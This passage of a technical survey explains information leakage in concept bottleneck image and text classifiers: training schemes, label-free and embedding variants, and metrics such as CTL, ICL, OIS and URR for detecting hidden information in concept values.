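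The running example suggests why leakage levels off instead of disappearing. The earlier shift from −3 to −2.5 added little to the concept loss, and a difference between more extreme scores adds even less. If training has pushed the score for c1 to −9 on inputs with neither concept and to −8 on inputs with c2 alone, removing the difference would reduce the average concept loss by only 0.00005. The clean encoder would then have the lower total loss only if λ were above 6,000.

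### Probabilities or logits

A score and its probability contain the same information, because the sigmoid can be reversed. But the sigmoid makes differences between extreme scores much harder to use. Scores of −9 and −8 become probabilities of 0.0001 and 0.0003. A class predictor would need weights almost 5,000 times as large to separate these probabilities as well as it separated the scores, and training rarely produces such weights. Soft concepts should therefore leak less than logits at the same λ, and their leakage should level off at a lower value.

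The sigmoid also shrinks the gradient of the task loss with respect to the score. In the earlier calculation, with scores of −3 and +3, this gradient pushed the score up with a strength of 0.5. If the class predictor makes the same predictions from probabilities, the strength falls to 0.15, so the concept loss outweighs the task loss at any λ above about 3, instead of about 10.

Experiments support this, though none fully isolates leakage. In the three-concept experiment by Mahinpei and colleagues, sequential training reached 95.9% accuracy with unbounded scores and 89.5% with sigmoid outputs. The true concepts allow only 74.5%, so sigmoid outputs reduced the excess accuracy but did not remove it. When Koh and colleagues switched their joint CUB model from logits to probabilities, the species error rate rose from 19.9% to 22.4%, but interventions worked better. They suspected that the sigmoid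 makes optimisation harder. Losing leaked information would also explain both changes.

Soft concepts also let a user enter 0 or 1 directly, without choosing a percentile. Hard concepts allow only those two values.

### Choosing a scheme, an encoding and a weight

These results support starting with the cleanest option and giving up cleanliness only for a measured gain:

1. Train an independent CBM with soft concepts. If its task accuracy is good enough, stop there.
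2. If it falls well short of the ceiling set by the true concepts, keep the encoder and retrain the class predictor on its probabilities. This makes the model sequential. Havasi, Parbhoo and Doshi-Velez (2022), in *Addressing Leakage in Concept Bottleneck Models*, warn that training on probabilities improves the answers at the expense of interventions, so test both.
3. Use joint training if the encoder itself has to adapt to the task, for example because the concept labels are noisy. Keep the soft concepts and try weights from about 0.1 to 10 on the average concept loss, with several random seeds for each.
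4. Find the weights at which leakage has stopped falling, and choose the one with the best task accuracy among them.
5. Switch to logits only if training with probabilities fails and users will seldom need to correct concepts.

The clearest sign that the weight is too low is a task accuracy above the ceiling. Two other signs are a class predictor that does worse with true concepts than with predicted ones, and a large drop in accuracy after swapping encoders between two training runs.

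*Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* adds a check that takes more compute, which is to shuffle the concept labels among the training images and retrain the model. The shuffled labels are unrelated to the images, so accuracy well above chance means information about the answer is passing through the concept layer in some other way.

As the concept-loss weight λ grows, joint training should approach sequential training, because the concept loss increasingly determines the encoder. If the joint model's concept and task accuracy are both clearly lower than the sequential model's, the optimisation is failing, and the remedy is a lower λ or a different learning rate.

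## Representing a concept as a vector

Independent, sequential and joint training all need concept labels for the task's own images, and few datasets have them. Builders need fewer labels if they represent each concept as a fixed direction in the activations of a trained network, because a small set of examples, or just the concept's name, can define the direction. Other models compute a new vector for each concept on every input, so that the vector can carry information that the labels omit.

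### Finding a concept's direction

A pretrained network f turns an input x into a list of d activations, f(x). The concept activation vector v is at right angles to the boundary of a linear classifier that separates the activations of examples with and without the concept. The concept's score for a new input is the projection of its activations onto v:

s(x) = ⟨f(x), v⟩ / ‖v‖²

Here ⟨f(x), v⟩ is the sum of the products of matching entries of f(x) and v, and ‖v‖² is the sum of the squared entries of v. *A Geometric Unification of Concept Learning with Concept Cones* (2025) describes two alternatives to the classifier. The first is to subtract the average activations of the negative examples from those of the positive examples. The second is to use matrix factorisation to find directions without labels and name them afterwards.

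The choice of examples affects the vector. Suppose a network has only two activations, which equal c1 and c2 from the running example, and the builder uses the difference of averages. In the chosen examples, c2 is present in 75% of those with c1 and 25% of those without it. The averages are (1, 0.75) with c1 and (0, 0.25) without it, so v = (1, 0.5) and ‖v‖² = 1.25.

| c1 | c2 | y | Activations | Score for c1 |
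|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | (0, 0) | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | (0, 1) | 0.4 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | (1, 0) | 0.8 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | (1, 1) | 1.2 |

A threshold of 0.6 on the score predicts c1 perfectly, and a threshold of 0.2 predicts y perfectly. The score therefore leaks information about c2, although nobody used the answers to find the direction.

A support vector machine (SVM) is a linear classifier that leaves the widest possible margin between the two groups. Trained on the same examples, it would find v = (1, 0), and its scores would be clean. But if c1 and c2 always occurred together in the examples, the SVM would give both activations equal weight. The negative examples can also change the angle of the boundary. Lee and colleagues describe work on abusive-language classifiers that, for this reason, averaged only the positive examples.

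### Post-hoc and label-free models

In *Post-hoc Concept Bottleneck Models*, Yuksekgonul, Wang and Zou (2022) used SVM directions to convert trained networks into CBMs. They froze the network, found each direction from 50 pairs of images, and trained a sparse linear class predictor (one with mostly zero weights) on the concept scores. The concept images can come from a different dataset than the task images. For the skin lesions in HAM10K, eight concepts from another dataset gave an AUROC of 0.947, compared with 0.963 for the original network. AUROC measures how well a model ranks malignant lesions above benign ones, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. On CUB, an ordinary CBM needed about 20 times as many annotations to perform similarly.

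The direction can come from CLIP, a model trained on images and their captions, without any example images. CLIP maps both images and text to vectors of the same length, and an image's vector is similar to the vector of a fitting caption. The vector for the word "stripes" can therefore serve as the direction for stripes. Yuksekgonul and colleagues took their concept names from ConceptNet, a database of facts such as "a cat has whiskers". On CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, accuracy was 60% with these concepts, 52% with labelled concepts, and 70% for the original network. Part of the gain over labelled concepts may come from having more concepts, 527 instead of 170.

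The text method works only if the network is CLIP's own image encoder, and CLIP is less reliable on specialist terms such as "blue whitish veils", a sign of melanoma.

Oikarinen, Nguyen and colleagues (2023), in *Label-Free Concept Bottleneck Models*, removed the first limit. Their procedure works with any image network and has four steps:

1. **Propose.** For each class, ask the language model GPT-3 for the most important features, for things commonly seen nearby, and for broader categories.
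2. **Filter.** Drop concepts longer than 30 characters, concepts too similar to a class name or to another concept, and concepts that CLIP barely detects in the training images.
3. **Match.** Add a linear layer to the frozen network, with one unit per concept. Compute CLIP's similarity between the concept's name and every training image, and train the unit so that its outputs follow the same pattern across images. Drop units that still match poorly on validation data.
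4. **Predict.** Train a sparse linear class predictor with 25 to 35 non-zero weights per class.

In the matching step, Oikarinen and colleagues standardise both patterns, cube every value and compare the results by cosine similarity. Cubing turns a value three standard deviations above the average into 27, while a value one standard deviation above stays at 1. The unit therefore has to match CLIP mainly on the images where the concept is strongest.

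On ImageNet, a collection of over a million photographs, the resulting model has 4,505 concepts and is 72% accurate, compared with 76% for the original network. On CUB it reaches 74%, compared with about 59% for the post-hoc CBM, mainly because it started from a more accurate network. Oikarinen and colleagues started from a network with 76.7% accuracy, while Yuksekgonul and colleagues reported 61.2% for theirs, so each CBM lost about 2.4 points.

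Later work adapts this method to specialist fields. For chest x-rays, *Causally Reliable Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) uses GPT-4o to propose concepts and a version of CLIP trained on medical images to score them. It then splits each concept's scores into two clusters to get yes-or-no labels. Such labels are often incomplete and noisy, so *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* also tests training with as few as 3% of the labels.

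Parisini and colleagues point out that label-free models are in effect CBMs with soft concepts and sequential training, so they can leak. The image–text model's vectors may carry information about the answer that the concept's name doesn't suggest. To measure this leakage, they propose running the label-free procedure on datasets that have human concept labels.

### Concepts grounded by an object detector

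A label-free unit is trained to match CLIP's similarity scores, so it is only as accurate as those scores. *VLG-CBM* (Srivastava, Yan and Weng, 2024) uses an object detector instead. A language model again proposes concepts for each class. Grounding DINO, a detector that accepts text descriptions, then searches each training image for the concepts proposed for that image's class and draws a box around each one it finds. A concept counts as present if the detector's confidence exceeds a threshold. The method drops concepts that the detector never finds, which removes proposals that no photograph can show, such as "loud music". It then trains the model sequentially on these labels and adds training images by cropping photographs to a single box.

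These labels have a weakness because the detector searches each photograph only for concepts proposed for its correct class. If the language model lists "hooked black bill" for only one species, only photographs of that species can receive the label. An encoder can therefore score well by recognising the species, as it can with the majority-voted labels in CUB.

Srivastava and colleagues also proved that a long list of concepts may restrict nothing. Suppose a concept layer computes k scores by projecting d activations onto random directions. For any linear predictor with weights w on the activations, some linear predictor on the scores approximates it with an expected squared error of at most

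λ_max · (1 − k/d) · ‖w‖²

where λ_max is the largest variance of the activations along any direction. The error falls to zero once k reaches d. At that point the scores form at least d independent equations in d unknowns, so the class predictor can in effect recover every activation. This helps to explain why even concept lists of random words can give accurate models. The label-free ImageNet model computes its 4,505 scores from only 2,048 activations, so its concept layer could pass on everything the original network's final layer used.

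The VLG-CBM paper's remedy is to limit the number of effective concepts, which is the average number of concepts with non-zero weights per class. The paper recommends a limit of five. At that limit, and with the same starting network, VLG-CBM is 76% accurate on CUB and the label-free model is 54% accurate.

Limiting the number of weights also makes short explanations more accurate. Many interfaces list only the few concepts that contributed most to an answer. When Srivastava and colleagues set all but the five largest weights per class to zero in a label-free CUB model, 49% of its predictions changed. A list of five concepts would have left out much of the basis for those predictions. In VLG-CBM, the same test changed 0.1% of predictions. However, limiting the weights doesn't clean the scores themselves. In the two-activation example, a single score was enough to reveal both c1 and y.

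### Discovering concepts before naming them

Post-hoc, label-free and VLG-CBM models usually start from a list of concepts, and the network may not represent all of them. Rao, Mahajan and colleagues (2024), in *Discover-then-Name*, reversed the order. They trained a sparse autoencoder, which rewrites CLIP's activations a as a sum of a few vectors from a large learned dictionary. If p_j is a dictionary vector and z_j ≥ 0 is its strength in a given image, training minimises

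‖a − Σ z_j p_j‖² + λ₁ Σ z_j

The first term rewards accurate reconstruction, and the second pushes most strengths to zero.

Rao and colleagues name each dictionary vector with the word whose CLIP text vector is most similar to it, chosen from the 20,000 most common English words. A sparse linear class predictor then uses the dictionary vectors' strengths in an image as concept values. For one image, the strongest concepts were "colorful", "spheres" and "fence", and the model predicted "ball pit". The same dictionary works for several tasks without retraining.

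A dictionary vector's name is less reliable when the vector is further from its assigned word. In a user study, the images that most strongly activated such vectors had less in common. The reconstruction term also trains the strengths to jointly preserve as much of the activations as possible, so the layer as a whole is not designed to discard information, and sparsity alone does not ensure that each strength contains only what its name suggests.

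The methods differ in the data they need:

| Model | Source of the concepts | Data for the concept layer |
|---|---|---|
| Post-hoc CBM with examples | experts or a labelled dataset | about 50 image pairs per concept, from any dataset |
| Post-hoc CBM with text | ConceptNet | concept names only; the network must be CLIP |
| Label-free CBM | language model | unlabelled task images, scored by CLIP |
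| VLG-CBM | language model | task images with class labels, searched by a detector |
| Discover-then-name | sparse autoencoder | a large unlabelled image set and a word list |

Two papers from 2026 build on the idea of discovering concepts first. *Concepts from Representations* (2026) extracts concepts from the network's activations, has a multimodal language model name and score them, and rebuilds each image's vector from a few of these concepts. *AnyBottle* (2026) aims to use fewer concepts. It starts with a pool of unnamed concepts, such as the dictionary of a sparse autoencoder, and an unrestricted classifier trained on the same frozen network. Each round adds the concept that best explains the CBM's remaining errors, considering only inputs where the CBM and the classifier disagree. The finished model can stop after a few concepts on easy inputs and use more on hard ones. Across six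 image and two text datasets, AnyBottle needed fewer concepts than earlier annotation-free methods and stayed close to the unrestricted classifier's accuracy.

Other successors add information about where a concept appears. *Hierarchical, Interpretable, Label-Free Concept Bottleneck Model* (2026) describes one model that predicts concepts for the whole image and for patches of it, and another that marks the region where each concept is active.

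The fixed-direction approach also works for text, because language models turn their input into activations too. To detect fraudulent emails, Bogani, Debole and colleagues (2026), in *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?*, trained one SVM per concept on the output of a frozen encoder. The model uses six concepts, including "time pressure" and "reply request", so that participants in a user study could keep track of them all, and its test accuracy is 92.3%. It follows the cleaner training scheme, since its class predictor is a logistic regression trained independently of the concept encoder.

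### Concept embedding models

If a fixed direction represents a concept, the class predictor still receives a single number for that concept. *Concept Embedding Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, Barbiero and colleagues, 2022) instead gives the predictor a vector, or embedding, for each concept, computed separately for each input. This is meant to keep accuracy high when the labelled concepts don't contain all the information the task needs.

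The encoder first computes a list of activations h. For each concept, two small layers turn h into a "present" vector v⁺ and an "absent" vector v⁻. A scoring function computes the probability p that the concept is present from both vectors, and the model mixes them:

v = p · v⁺ + (1 − p) · v⁻

The class predictor, normally a linear layer, receives the mixed vectors of all concepts. On CUB, with 112 concepts and 16 numbers per vector, it receives 1,792 numbers instead of 112. Training is joint, and the concept loss applies only to p.

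The mixture makes interventions simple. If the model gives p = 0.1 and an expert knows that the concept is present, setting p to 1 changes the vector from 0.1v⁺ + 0.9v⁻ to v⁺. To prepare the class predictor for interventions, RandInt sets each concept's p to its true label with probability 0.25 during training. Interventions help less without RandInt. When RandInt sets p, the vector for the wrong state is multiplied by zero, so the task loss changes only the vector for the correct state, while the concept loss still changes both.

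Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues compared the model with a soft CBM and with a network of the same size trained without concept labels. All three used a linear class predictor.

| Task | No concept labels | Soft CBM | Concept embedding model |
|---|---|---|---|
| XOR of two concepts | 99.3% | 51.4% | 99.2% |
| CUB | 73.4% | 73.0% | 77.1% |
| CelebA | 26.8% | 25.1% | 30.6% |

CelebA contains photographs of faces. In this task, eight attributes define 256 classes, but only six of the attributes serve as concepts.

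On the XOR task, a linear predictor given only the two true concepts reaches at most about 75% accuracy. A linear predictor given the embeddings does better, so the embeddings must contain additional information, such as whether the two concepts match.

Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues also reported that, on CUB, embeddings align with their concepts better than single numbers do. Their alignment score groups similar representations and checks whether the inputs in each group share the same concept label. The score tests only whether a representation contains its concept, not whether it contains other information. The network trained without concept labels scored slightly higher than the soft CBM, which suggests that a representation can score well just by grouping images by species.

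A later variant uses probabilistic embeddings. It predicts a distribution over vectors for each concept instead of a single vector, and a wide distribution indicates that the image leaves the concept uncertain.

### What the embeddings hide

The user of a concept embedding model reads p, while the class predictor uses v. In the running example, with labels only for c1, the model could produce the following for the two inputs without c1:

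| Input | p for c1 | "Present" vector | "Absent" vector | Mixed vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| neither concept | 0.05 | (3, 0) | (−3, 0) | (−2.7, 0) |
| c2 only | 0.05 | (3, 1) | (−3, 1) | (−2.7, 1) |

The probability is now clean. In the original example it was 0.05 for one input and 0.27 for the other, so an attentive user could have noticed the difference. Here the second entry of the vector encodes c2, and the user can't see this on the screen.

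An intervention doesn't remove this information either. If the user confirms that c1 is absent, the vectors become (−3, 0) and (−3, 1), and the model can still answer both inputs correctly. With a single score, the same confirmation turned a correct answer into a wrong one. So good results under intervention are poor evidence that a concept embedding model is clean. Parisini and colleagues found that models with more leakage can even do better under intervention.

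They estimated how much information the mixed vectors contain about the answer and about other concepts. Task accuracy rose with the information about the answer, but concept accuracy was not related to either kind of information. In ordinary CBMs, leakage falls as the concept weight rises. In concept embedding models, a higher concept weight and more frequent random interventions improved the concept predictions, but every setting they tried that did so also increased the information about other concepts. Across the same settings, the concept probabilities became cleaner, so the models that looked best to a user had the most interconcept leakage in their vectors.

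Parisini and colleagues could not subtract the information that the true concepts share, because estimates of mutual information aren't comparable between long vectors and single labels. When concepts are related, even a clean vector becomes more informative about the others as it represents its own concept more accurately. This could explain part of the increase on CUB, but it is less likely to explain the increase on synthetic data in which the concepts are only weakly related.

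They also found that random interventions can cause a form of task leakage, which they call alignment leakage. After a correct intervention, the class predictor receives only the vector that matches the true label. Training can therefore reduce the task loss by putting more information about the answer into the matching vector than into the other one.

Suppose c2 is present and c1 is absent, and the second entry is 1 in the "absent" vector for c1 but 0 in the "present" vector. If the model wrongly gives c1 a probability of 0.9, the second entry of the mixed vector is 0.1. When the user corrects c1, that entry rises to 1. The correction also gives the class predictor information about c2, so the answer may improve for a reason unrelated to c1. Parisini and colleagues found alignment leakage on CUB and TabularToy but not on dSprites, 3dshapes or HAM10K. The leakage was stronger with a high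 concept weight and frequent random interventions.

The accuracy of these models depends little on the number of concepts, which is another sign of leakage. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues obtained 77.1% task accuracy on CUB with all 112 concepts and 76.8% with a random 28. Parisini and colleagues note that accuracy stays essentially the same even with 90% of the concepts removed. CUB's voted labels are highly redundant, so a small set can identify many species without leakage. But the soft CBM lost much more accuracy in the same experiment, so leakage better explains most of the difference between the models.

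The designers reply that the extra information is intended, since they gave each concept a vector so that it could hold more than a yes or no. A linear classifier predicted the other 84 concepts with 94% accuracy from the embeddings of the model trained on 28. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues took this to mean that the embeddings are more interpretable than unlabelled activations. Under Parisini and colleagues' definition, however, this kind of information is interconcept leakage wherever it exceeds what the true labels share. Espinosa Zarlenga has since argued that such leakage can be benign when the concepts are incomplete.

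The two sides therefore largely agree on what the vectors contain but disagree about what a concept model is for. The designers have a good case if the aim is an accurate model that responds well to corrections. But their reply doesn't help if the listed concepts are meant to explain the model's answer, because two inputs with the same concept probabilities can still get different answers.

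## Measuring whether a concept carries hidden information

A model can have perfect concept accuracy even when its concept values carry a lot of hidden information. Parisini and colleagues trained two soft CBMs on 3dshapes, with concept weights of 0.1 and 0.01. On test data, both had concept and task accuracies of 100%. When the true concepts replaced the predicted ones, task accuracy stayed at 100% for the model with the higher weight but fell to about 33% for the other, although a class predictor trained on the true concepts reaches 100%.

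As in the running example, concept accuracy depends only on which side of a threshold each value falls. AUROC is slightly more sensitive because it compares the scores of inputs with the concept to those of inputs without it. But it ignores differences within each group, and both 3dshapes models also scored 1.000 on it. Parisini and colleagues found similar pairs of models on other datasets. Two TabularToy models had concept accuracies of 99.3% and 99.5%, but supplying the true concepts lowered one model's task accuracy by 30 points and did not lower the other's.

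### The findings of 2021

Two papers from 2021 showed that concept values can carry information beyond the concepts they represent. In one, Mahinpei and colleagues trained an encoder to predict "is a four" and "is a five", and its outputs helped to predict whether other digits were odd or even. To explain this, they computed the direction along which the digit images vary most. An image's position along that direction predicts odd or even with 86% accuracy by itself, and the "is a four" output had a correlation of −0.72 with that position. The encoder had thus recorded much of what distinguishes the images, although it was never given odd or even labels.

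They also introduced a purity test for concepts that are independent in the data. The test trains a classifier to predict each concept from each unit of the concept layer. A clean unit gives an AUROC near 1 for its own concept and near 0.5, the score from guessing, for the others. In their three-concept task, units in jointly trained models scored above 0.6 for other concepts even when all three concepts had labels. When one concept had no label, each of the other two units predicted it with an AUROC of about 0.75.

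Margeloiu and colleagues used saliency maps, which estimate how strongly each pixel affects a concept's value. They tried three ways of computing the maps, and none highlighted the bird's leg for the concept "leg colour". The maps for "bill shape" also covered areas outside the bill.

However, a saliency map is weak evidence of leakage. The independently trained encoder produced the same kind of map as the jointly trained one, and both may have inferred the leg colour from the rest of the bird. Margeloiu and colleagues also acknowledge that existing saliency methods may not suit concept models. The maps are more useful for checking whether an encoder relies on the right part of the image than for measuring what its output contains.

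### Training on labels that contain no information

The digit experiment worked because the concept labels were useless for the task, so any accuracy above chance had to come from leakage. *Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022) uses this idea as a control experiment, with two synthetic datasets whose concept labels are unrelated to the answer. A CBM with soft concepts was highly accurate on both, but with hard concepts accuracy fell to about 50%, which is chance.

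The paper also tests Monte Carlo dropout, which runs the encoder several times with random units switched off and averages the results. Averaging the probabilities gave higher task accuracy than averaging values already rounded to 0 or 1. The paper attributes the difference to leakage, so averaged soft outputs can still carry hidden information.

*Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* applies the same idea to real datasets with a shuffled-label check. Each image receives another image's complete list of concept labels, so the concepts keep their frequencies and relations to one another. On CIFAR-100, where random guessing is 1% accurate, a hard CBM trained this way reached 1.0% task accuracy. A label-free CBM reached 65.3%, compared with 64.8% when trained with the correct labels.

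The label-free procedure normally drops concepts that its units match poorly. With shuffled labels it would have dropped all of them, so this filter had to be switched off for the experiment. The result shows that the layer can pass on class information even if its units mean nothing, much as Srivastava and colleagues proved for random directions, but the experiment doesn't measure how much hidden information the properly trained model uses.

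Hard models can pass the test for an uninteresting reason. If the labels are unpredictable, the best estimate for every image is the concept's overall frequency, which always rounds to the same value. A constant concept can't leak information, but the same model trained on real labels has concepts that vary and so could leak.

### Replacing every predicted concept

Interventions provide a test that needs no retraining. The tester replaces all the predicted concepts with the true ones and measures the task accuracy again. To separate leakage from the effect of a class predictor that is too simple, Parisini and colleagues define an intervention score:

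S = A_ref − A_true

A_true is the accuracy of the model's own class predictor when it receives the true concepts. A_ref is the accuracy of a class predictor of the same kind trained on the true concepts. For the leaky 3dshapes model, S is 1.000 − 0.326 = 0.674.

The score can be zero for a badly leaking model. In the running example, A_ref and A_true are both 75%, so S is 0. The leakage shows up only when A_true is compared with the accuracy before the intervention, which was 100%. *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* makes this comparison between a model's accuracy with its own concepts and its accuracy with the true ones. This comparison is more informative than S when the concept set is incomplete.

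S is also zero by construction for an independently trained model, because its class predictor is the reference predictor.

Parisini and colleagues conclude that good intervention results don't rule out leakage. Their further claim that poor results always indicate leakage is too strong, because faulty replacement labels can also lower accuracy, as Shin and colleagues' experiment with hidden body parts showed. Label-free models have no true activation to insert, so testers choose a value by convention, such as the average activation of training images with the same label. That choice may partly explain a fall in accuracy.

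Espinosa Zarlenga gives interventions more weight. He argues that the claim "leakage makes a model uninterpretable" can't be tested until someone defines interpretability, and that interventions at least provide an operational test of whether a model uses concepts as an expert would. This is a good reason to rely on interventions when the model is meant to accept corrections, but a poor one when users read the concepts as an explanation, because the running example scores zero while giving opposite answers to inputs with the same explanation.

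### Comparing predicted concepts with true ones

The concepts-task leakage score (CTL) of Parisini and colleagues measures directly how much more a predicted concept reveals about the answer than the true concept does. For concept i, with predicted value ĉi,

CTLi = max(0, I(ĉi; y)/H(y) − I(ci; y)/H(y))

Dividing by H(y) turns each quantity into a share of the uncertainty about the answer. In the running example, H(y) is 0.811 bits and I(c1; y) is 0.311 bits, so the true concept's share is 0.38. The leaky score determines the answer, so its share is 1, and CTL is the difference, 0.62. A clean encoder would score 0. If the difference is negative, the model has learned the concept poorly, and the formula sets the score to 0. A model's CTL is the average over its concepts.

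The interconcept leakage score (ICL) makes a similar comparison for a pair of concepts:

ICLij = max(0, I(ĉi; ĉj)/√(H(ĉi)H(ĉj)) − I(ci; cj)/√(H(ci)H(cj)))

Suppose c2 in the example also had labels and its own clean value. The leaky score for c1 is −3 or −1 with probability 1/4 each and +3 with probability 1/2, so its entropy is 1.5 bits. It shares 0.5 bits with c2, whose entropy is 1 bit. The true concepts share no information, so ICL is 0.5/√(1.5 × 1) = 0.41.

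The ICL formula compares two predicted values, while interconcept leakage is defined by comparing one concept's predicted value with another concept's true label. Two units that both encoded the background of a photograph would therefore raise ICL even if neither revealed the other's concept. The background is still hidden information, but a builder going by the score's name would mistake it for information about the other concept.

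Real concept values are continuous, so Parisini and colleagues estimate the information from the distances between neighbouring examples. Both scores stayed close to zero for hard CBMs on every dataset tested, and both correctly ranked the matched pairs of models. The table below shows their correlations with the intervention score S across soft and logit CBMs trained with different concept weights. The last column shows the correlations for an older measure, the oracle impurity score (OIS).

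| Dataset | CTL | ICL | OIS |
|---|---|---|---|
| TabularToy, weakly related concepts | 0.75 | 0.69 | 0.49 |
| TabularToy, strongly related concepts | 0.54 | 0.51 | 0.27 |
| dSprites, unrelated concepts | 0.83 | 0.68 | 0.70 |
| dSprites, related concepts | 0.67 | 0.48 | 0.55 |
| 3dshapes, unrelated concepts | 0.84 | 0.86 | 0.82 |
| 3dshapes, related concepts | 0.79 | 0.69 | 0.70 |
| CUB | 0.72 | 0.67 | 0.44 |
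| HAM10K | 0.49 | 0.41 | −0.06 |

CTL's correlation is the highest on seven of the eight datasets and statistically significant on all of them. However, S is an imperfect benchmark because it misses some leakage, so a low correlation could mean that CTL is wrong or that it detects leakage S can't.

Scores for single concepts are often more useful than averages. Leakage was uneven across concepts. In one matched pair, the two models leaked about equally in one concept but differed in others. A builder can use CTLi to find the concepts that are riskiest to correct.

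### Where the information scores go wrong

Mutual information does not depend on the size of the difference between encoder outputs. If the encoder in the example output −2.99 instead of −1, the exact CTL would still be 0.62, although a class predictor would need very large weights to use the difference. An estimate from a limited number of noisy examples would probably miss this difference. CTL therefore measures information that is present and detectable, which may be more than the class predictor uses.

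Wrong labels can make a clean encoder look leaky. Suppose annotators get c1 wrong 10% of the time, but the encoder always outputs the true value of c1. The true concept accounts for 0.38 of the uncertainty about the answer, and the faulty labels account for only 0.21. This gives a CTL of 0.17, which comes entirely from the encoder being more accurate than the annotators.

CTL can also miss leakage, because it subtracts one total from another. An encoder that loses some information about its own concept and gains the same amount of hidden information about the answer scores 0. *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods* avoids this by measuring what all the predicted concepts add once the true concepts are known:

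I(y; ĉ | c) = H(y | c) − H(y | ĉ, c)

To estimate the leakage, the tester trains one classifier to predict the answer from the true concepts and another to predict it from both the true and predicted concepts. The difference between their average log losses on test data is the estimate. In the example, it is 0.5 − 0 = 0.5 bits. Dividing that by H(y) gives 0.62 again, because the two measures agree whenever the predicted value determines the true concept.

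The paper tests the method on synthetic data with 30 controlled levels of leakage. In nearly all configurations, the estimates fell as the true leakage fell, but they depended on the classifier. Gradient-boosted decision trees (XGBoost) were the most reliable. Random forests often gave negative estimates, especially with noisy data or few examples, even though the true quantity cannot be negative. In a preliminary test on jointly trained CBMs, the estimate fell as the concept weight rose, as expected, but this test also used synthetic data.

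This measure cannot detect leakage on CUB with majority-voted labels. The 112 voted concepts together determine the species, so H(y | c) is 0 and an encoder's values cannot add any information about the species. Every encoder therefore scores 0, however much its values leak. CTL avoids this problem because it considers one concept at a time.

### Looking for a particular piece of information

All of these scores except ICL concern the answer, but a concept value can also carry information irrelevant to it. Almudévar and colleagues measure this with the uncertainty reduction ratio (URR). The tester picks a property n that is not in the concept set and calculates how much the model's concept representations z reveal about it beyond the true concepts:

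URR = I(n; z | c) / H(n)

As before, two classifiers provide the estimate, but they predict n instead of the answer. In the example, n can be the unlabelled c2. The score leaks half a bit about c2, which has an entropy of 1 bit, so URR is 50%.

On Shapes3D, a standard CBM had a URR of 18% for unlabelled properties that mattered for the task and 21% for those that didn't. A network trained without concepts had URRs of 46% and 43%. Concept training therefore removed much of the hidden information but not all of it, and the CBM retained similar shares of the relevant and irrelevant information. Penalties aimed at hidden information can bring both figures to zero.

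On CUB, the standard CBM and the ordinary network both scored 3.8%. These low scores don't mean that the representations are clean. URR can't exceed the uncertainty that remains once the true concepts are known, and CUB's voted labels reveal the species and most of the other attributes, so there was little left for either network to leak.

URR requires labels for the hidden property, but a builder who had them for the whole dataset could add the property as a concept. Almudévar and colleagues therefore looked for a substitute that needs only the concept labels. One candidate was the oracle impurity score.

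### The dispute over impurity scores

Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues introduced the oracle impurity score and the niche impurity score (NIS) in 2023. OIS extends the purity test to concepts that are related in the data. For each pair of concepts, a small neural network predicts the true concept j from the representation of concept i, and its AUROC is the entry πij of a table. A second table comes from networks that start from the true concept i instead. With k concepts, the score is

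OIS = (2/k) · ‖π(ĉ, c) − π(c, c)‖

where ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. In the example with a clean value for c2, the leaky score predicts c2 with an AUROC of 0.875, and the true c1 predicts it with 0.5. All other differences are zero, so OIS is 0.375.

NIS tests for information spread over several units by measuring how well a group of representations predicts a concept outside the group.

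Parisini and colleagues reject both scores. They found that OIS was well above zero for hard CBMs, which they regard as free of leakage by construction, and was about as high as for models with substantial leakage. OIS also varied widely when they re-evaluated the same model, because each evaluation trains new networks. NIS was also high for hard CBMs, and in the matched pairs it tended to be lower for the model that leaked more.

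The first result is unsurprising because OIS squares the differences, so errors in opposite directions don't cancel out. If a typical AUROC estimate is off by 0.05, a perfectly clean model with many concepts gets an OIS of about 0.1. Poorly learned concepts also raise the score, because they predict related concepts less well than the true labels do. Some of the excess could be real, since a hard encoder whose mistakes depend on another concept carries information about that concept.

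Almudévar and colleagues reach a more favourable conclusion. They compared how OIS and URR rank different kinds of model. The rank correlation, which is 1 if the rankings are identical, was 0.90 on MPI3D, 0.81 on Shapes3D, 0.86 on CIFAR-10, 0.89 on CUB and 0.66 on AwA2. The AwA2 figure is not statistically significant (p = 0.07). Each comparison also used at most nine models, and three of these were versions of their own penalised model. Those three had low values on both measures and could account for much of the agreement.

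The two sets of results are compatible. A score that is too high for every model can still rank the models correctly if the differences between them are larger than the noise. Almudévar and colleagues compared very different designs, while Parisini and colleagues wanted to distinguish similar models and to recognise a clean one. Even in the correlations Parisini and colleagues report, OIS slightly outperforms ICL, their own measure of interconcept leakage, on three of the eight datasets, though it does much worse on TabularToy, CUB and HAM10K.

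OIS is therefore acceptable for ranking clearly different designs when a hard CBM on the same data serves as the baseline, but it can't show that a model is clean. No comparable evidence supports NIS, and its results for hard CBMs are reason enough to avoid it.

### Irrelevant concepts

Schoen, Abeloos and Herbin (2025), in *Measuring and Addressing Information Leakage in Concept Bottleneck Models*, use "leakage" differently, to mean that a decision rests on irrelevant information. Their metric, irrelevant concept contribution (ICC), measures the contribution of irrelevant concepts to a decision. They report that models can match the best accuracy on commonly used datasets using only relevant concepts that support the answer.

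This addresses a real fault in explanations, but not hidden information within a concept. In the running example, a check on relevance alone would accept c1 because it is plainly relevant to the answer, even though its score also reveals c2.

### Which tests to combine

The tests differ in cost and in the models they suit:

| Test | What it needs besides the model | Best use |
|---|---|---|
| Replacing all concepts | true concepts for the test data | first check on any model that will accept corrections |
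| CTL and ICL | true concepts and repeated estimates | choosing a concept weight, finding the worst concepts |
| I(y; ĉ \| c) | two well-calibrated classifiers | leakage spread over several concepts |
| URR | labels for the suspected property | a specific worry, including irrelevant information |
| OIS | a network for each pair of concepts, or 12,432 for CUB | ranking very different designs |
| Shuffled labels | training the model again | checking whether a label-free layer restricts anything |

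For a model with one number per concept, a sensible first step is to train a hard CBM independently on the same data. Its CTL and ICL scores provide a baseline for little or no leakage. The builder can then compare the original model's task accuracy before and after replacing all the concepts, and calculate CTL for each concept over several training runs. None of these scores has an accepted threshold, so their difference from the hard model's scores matters more than the scores themselves.

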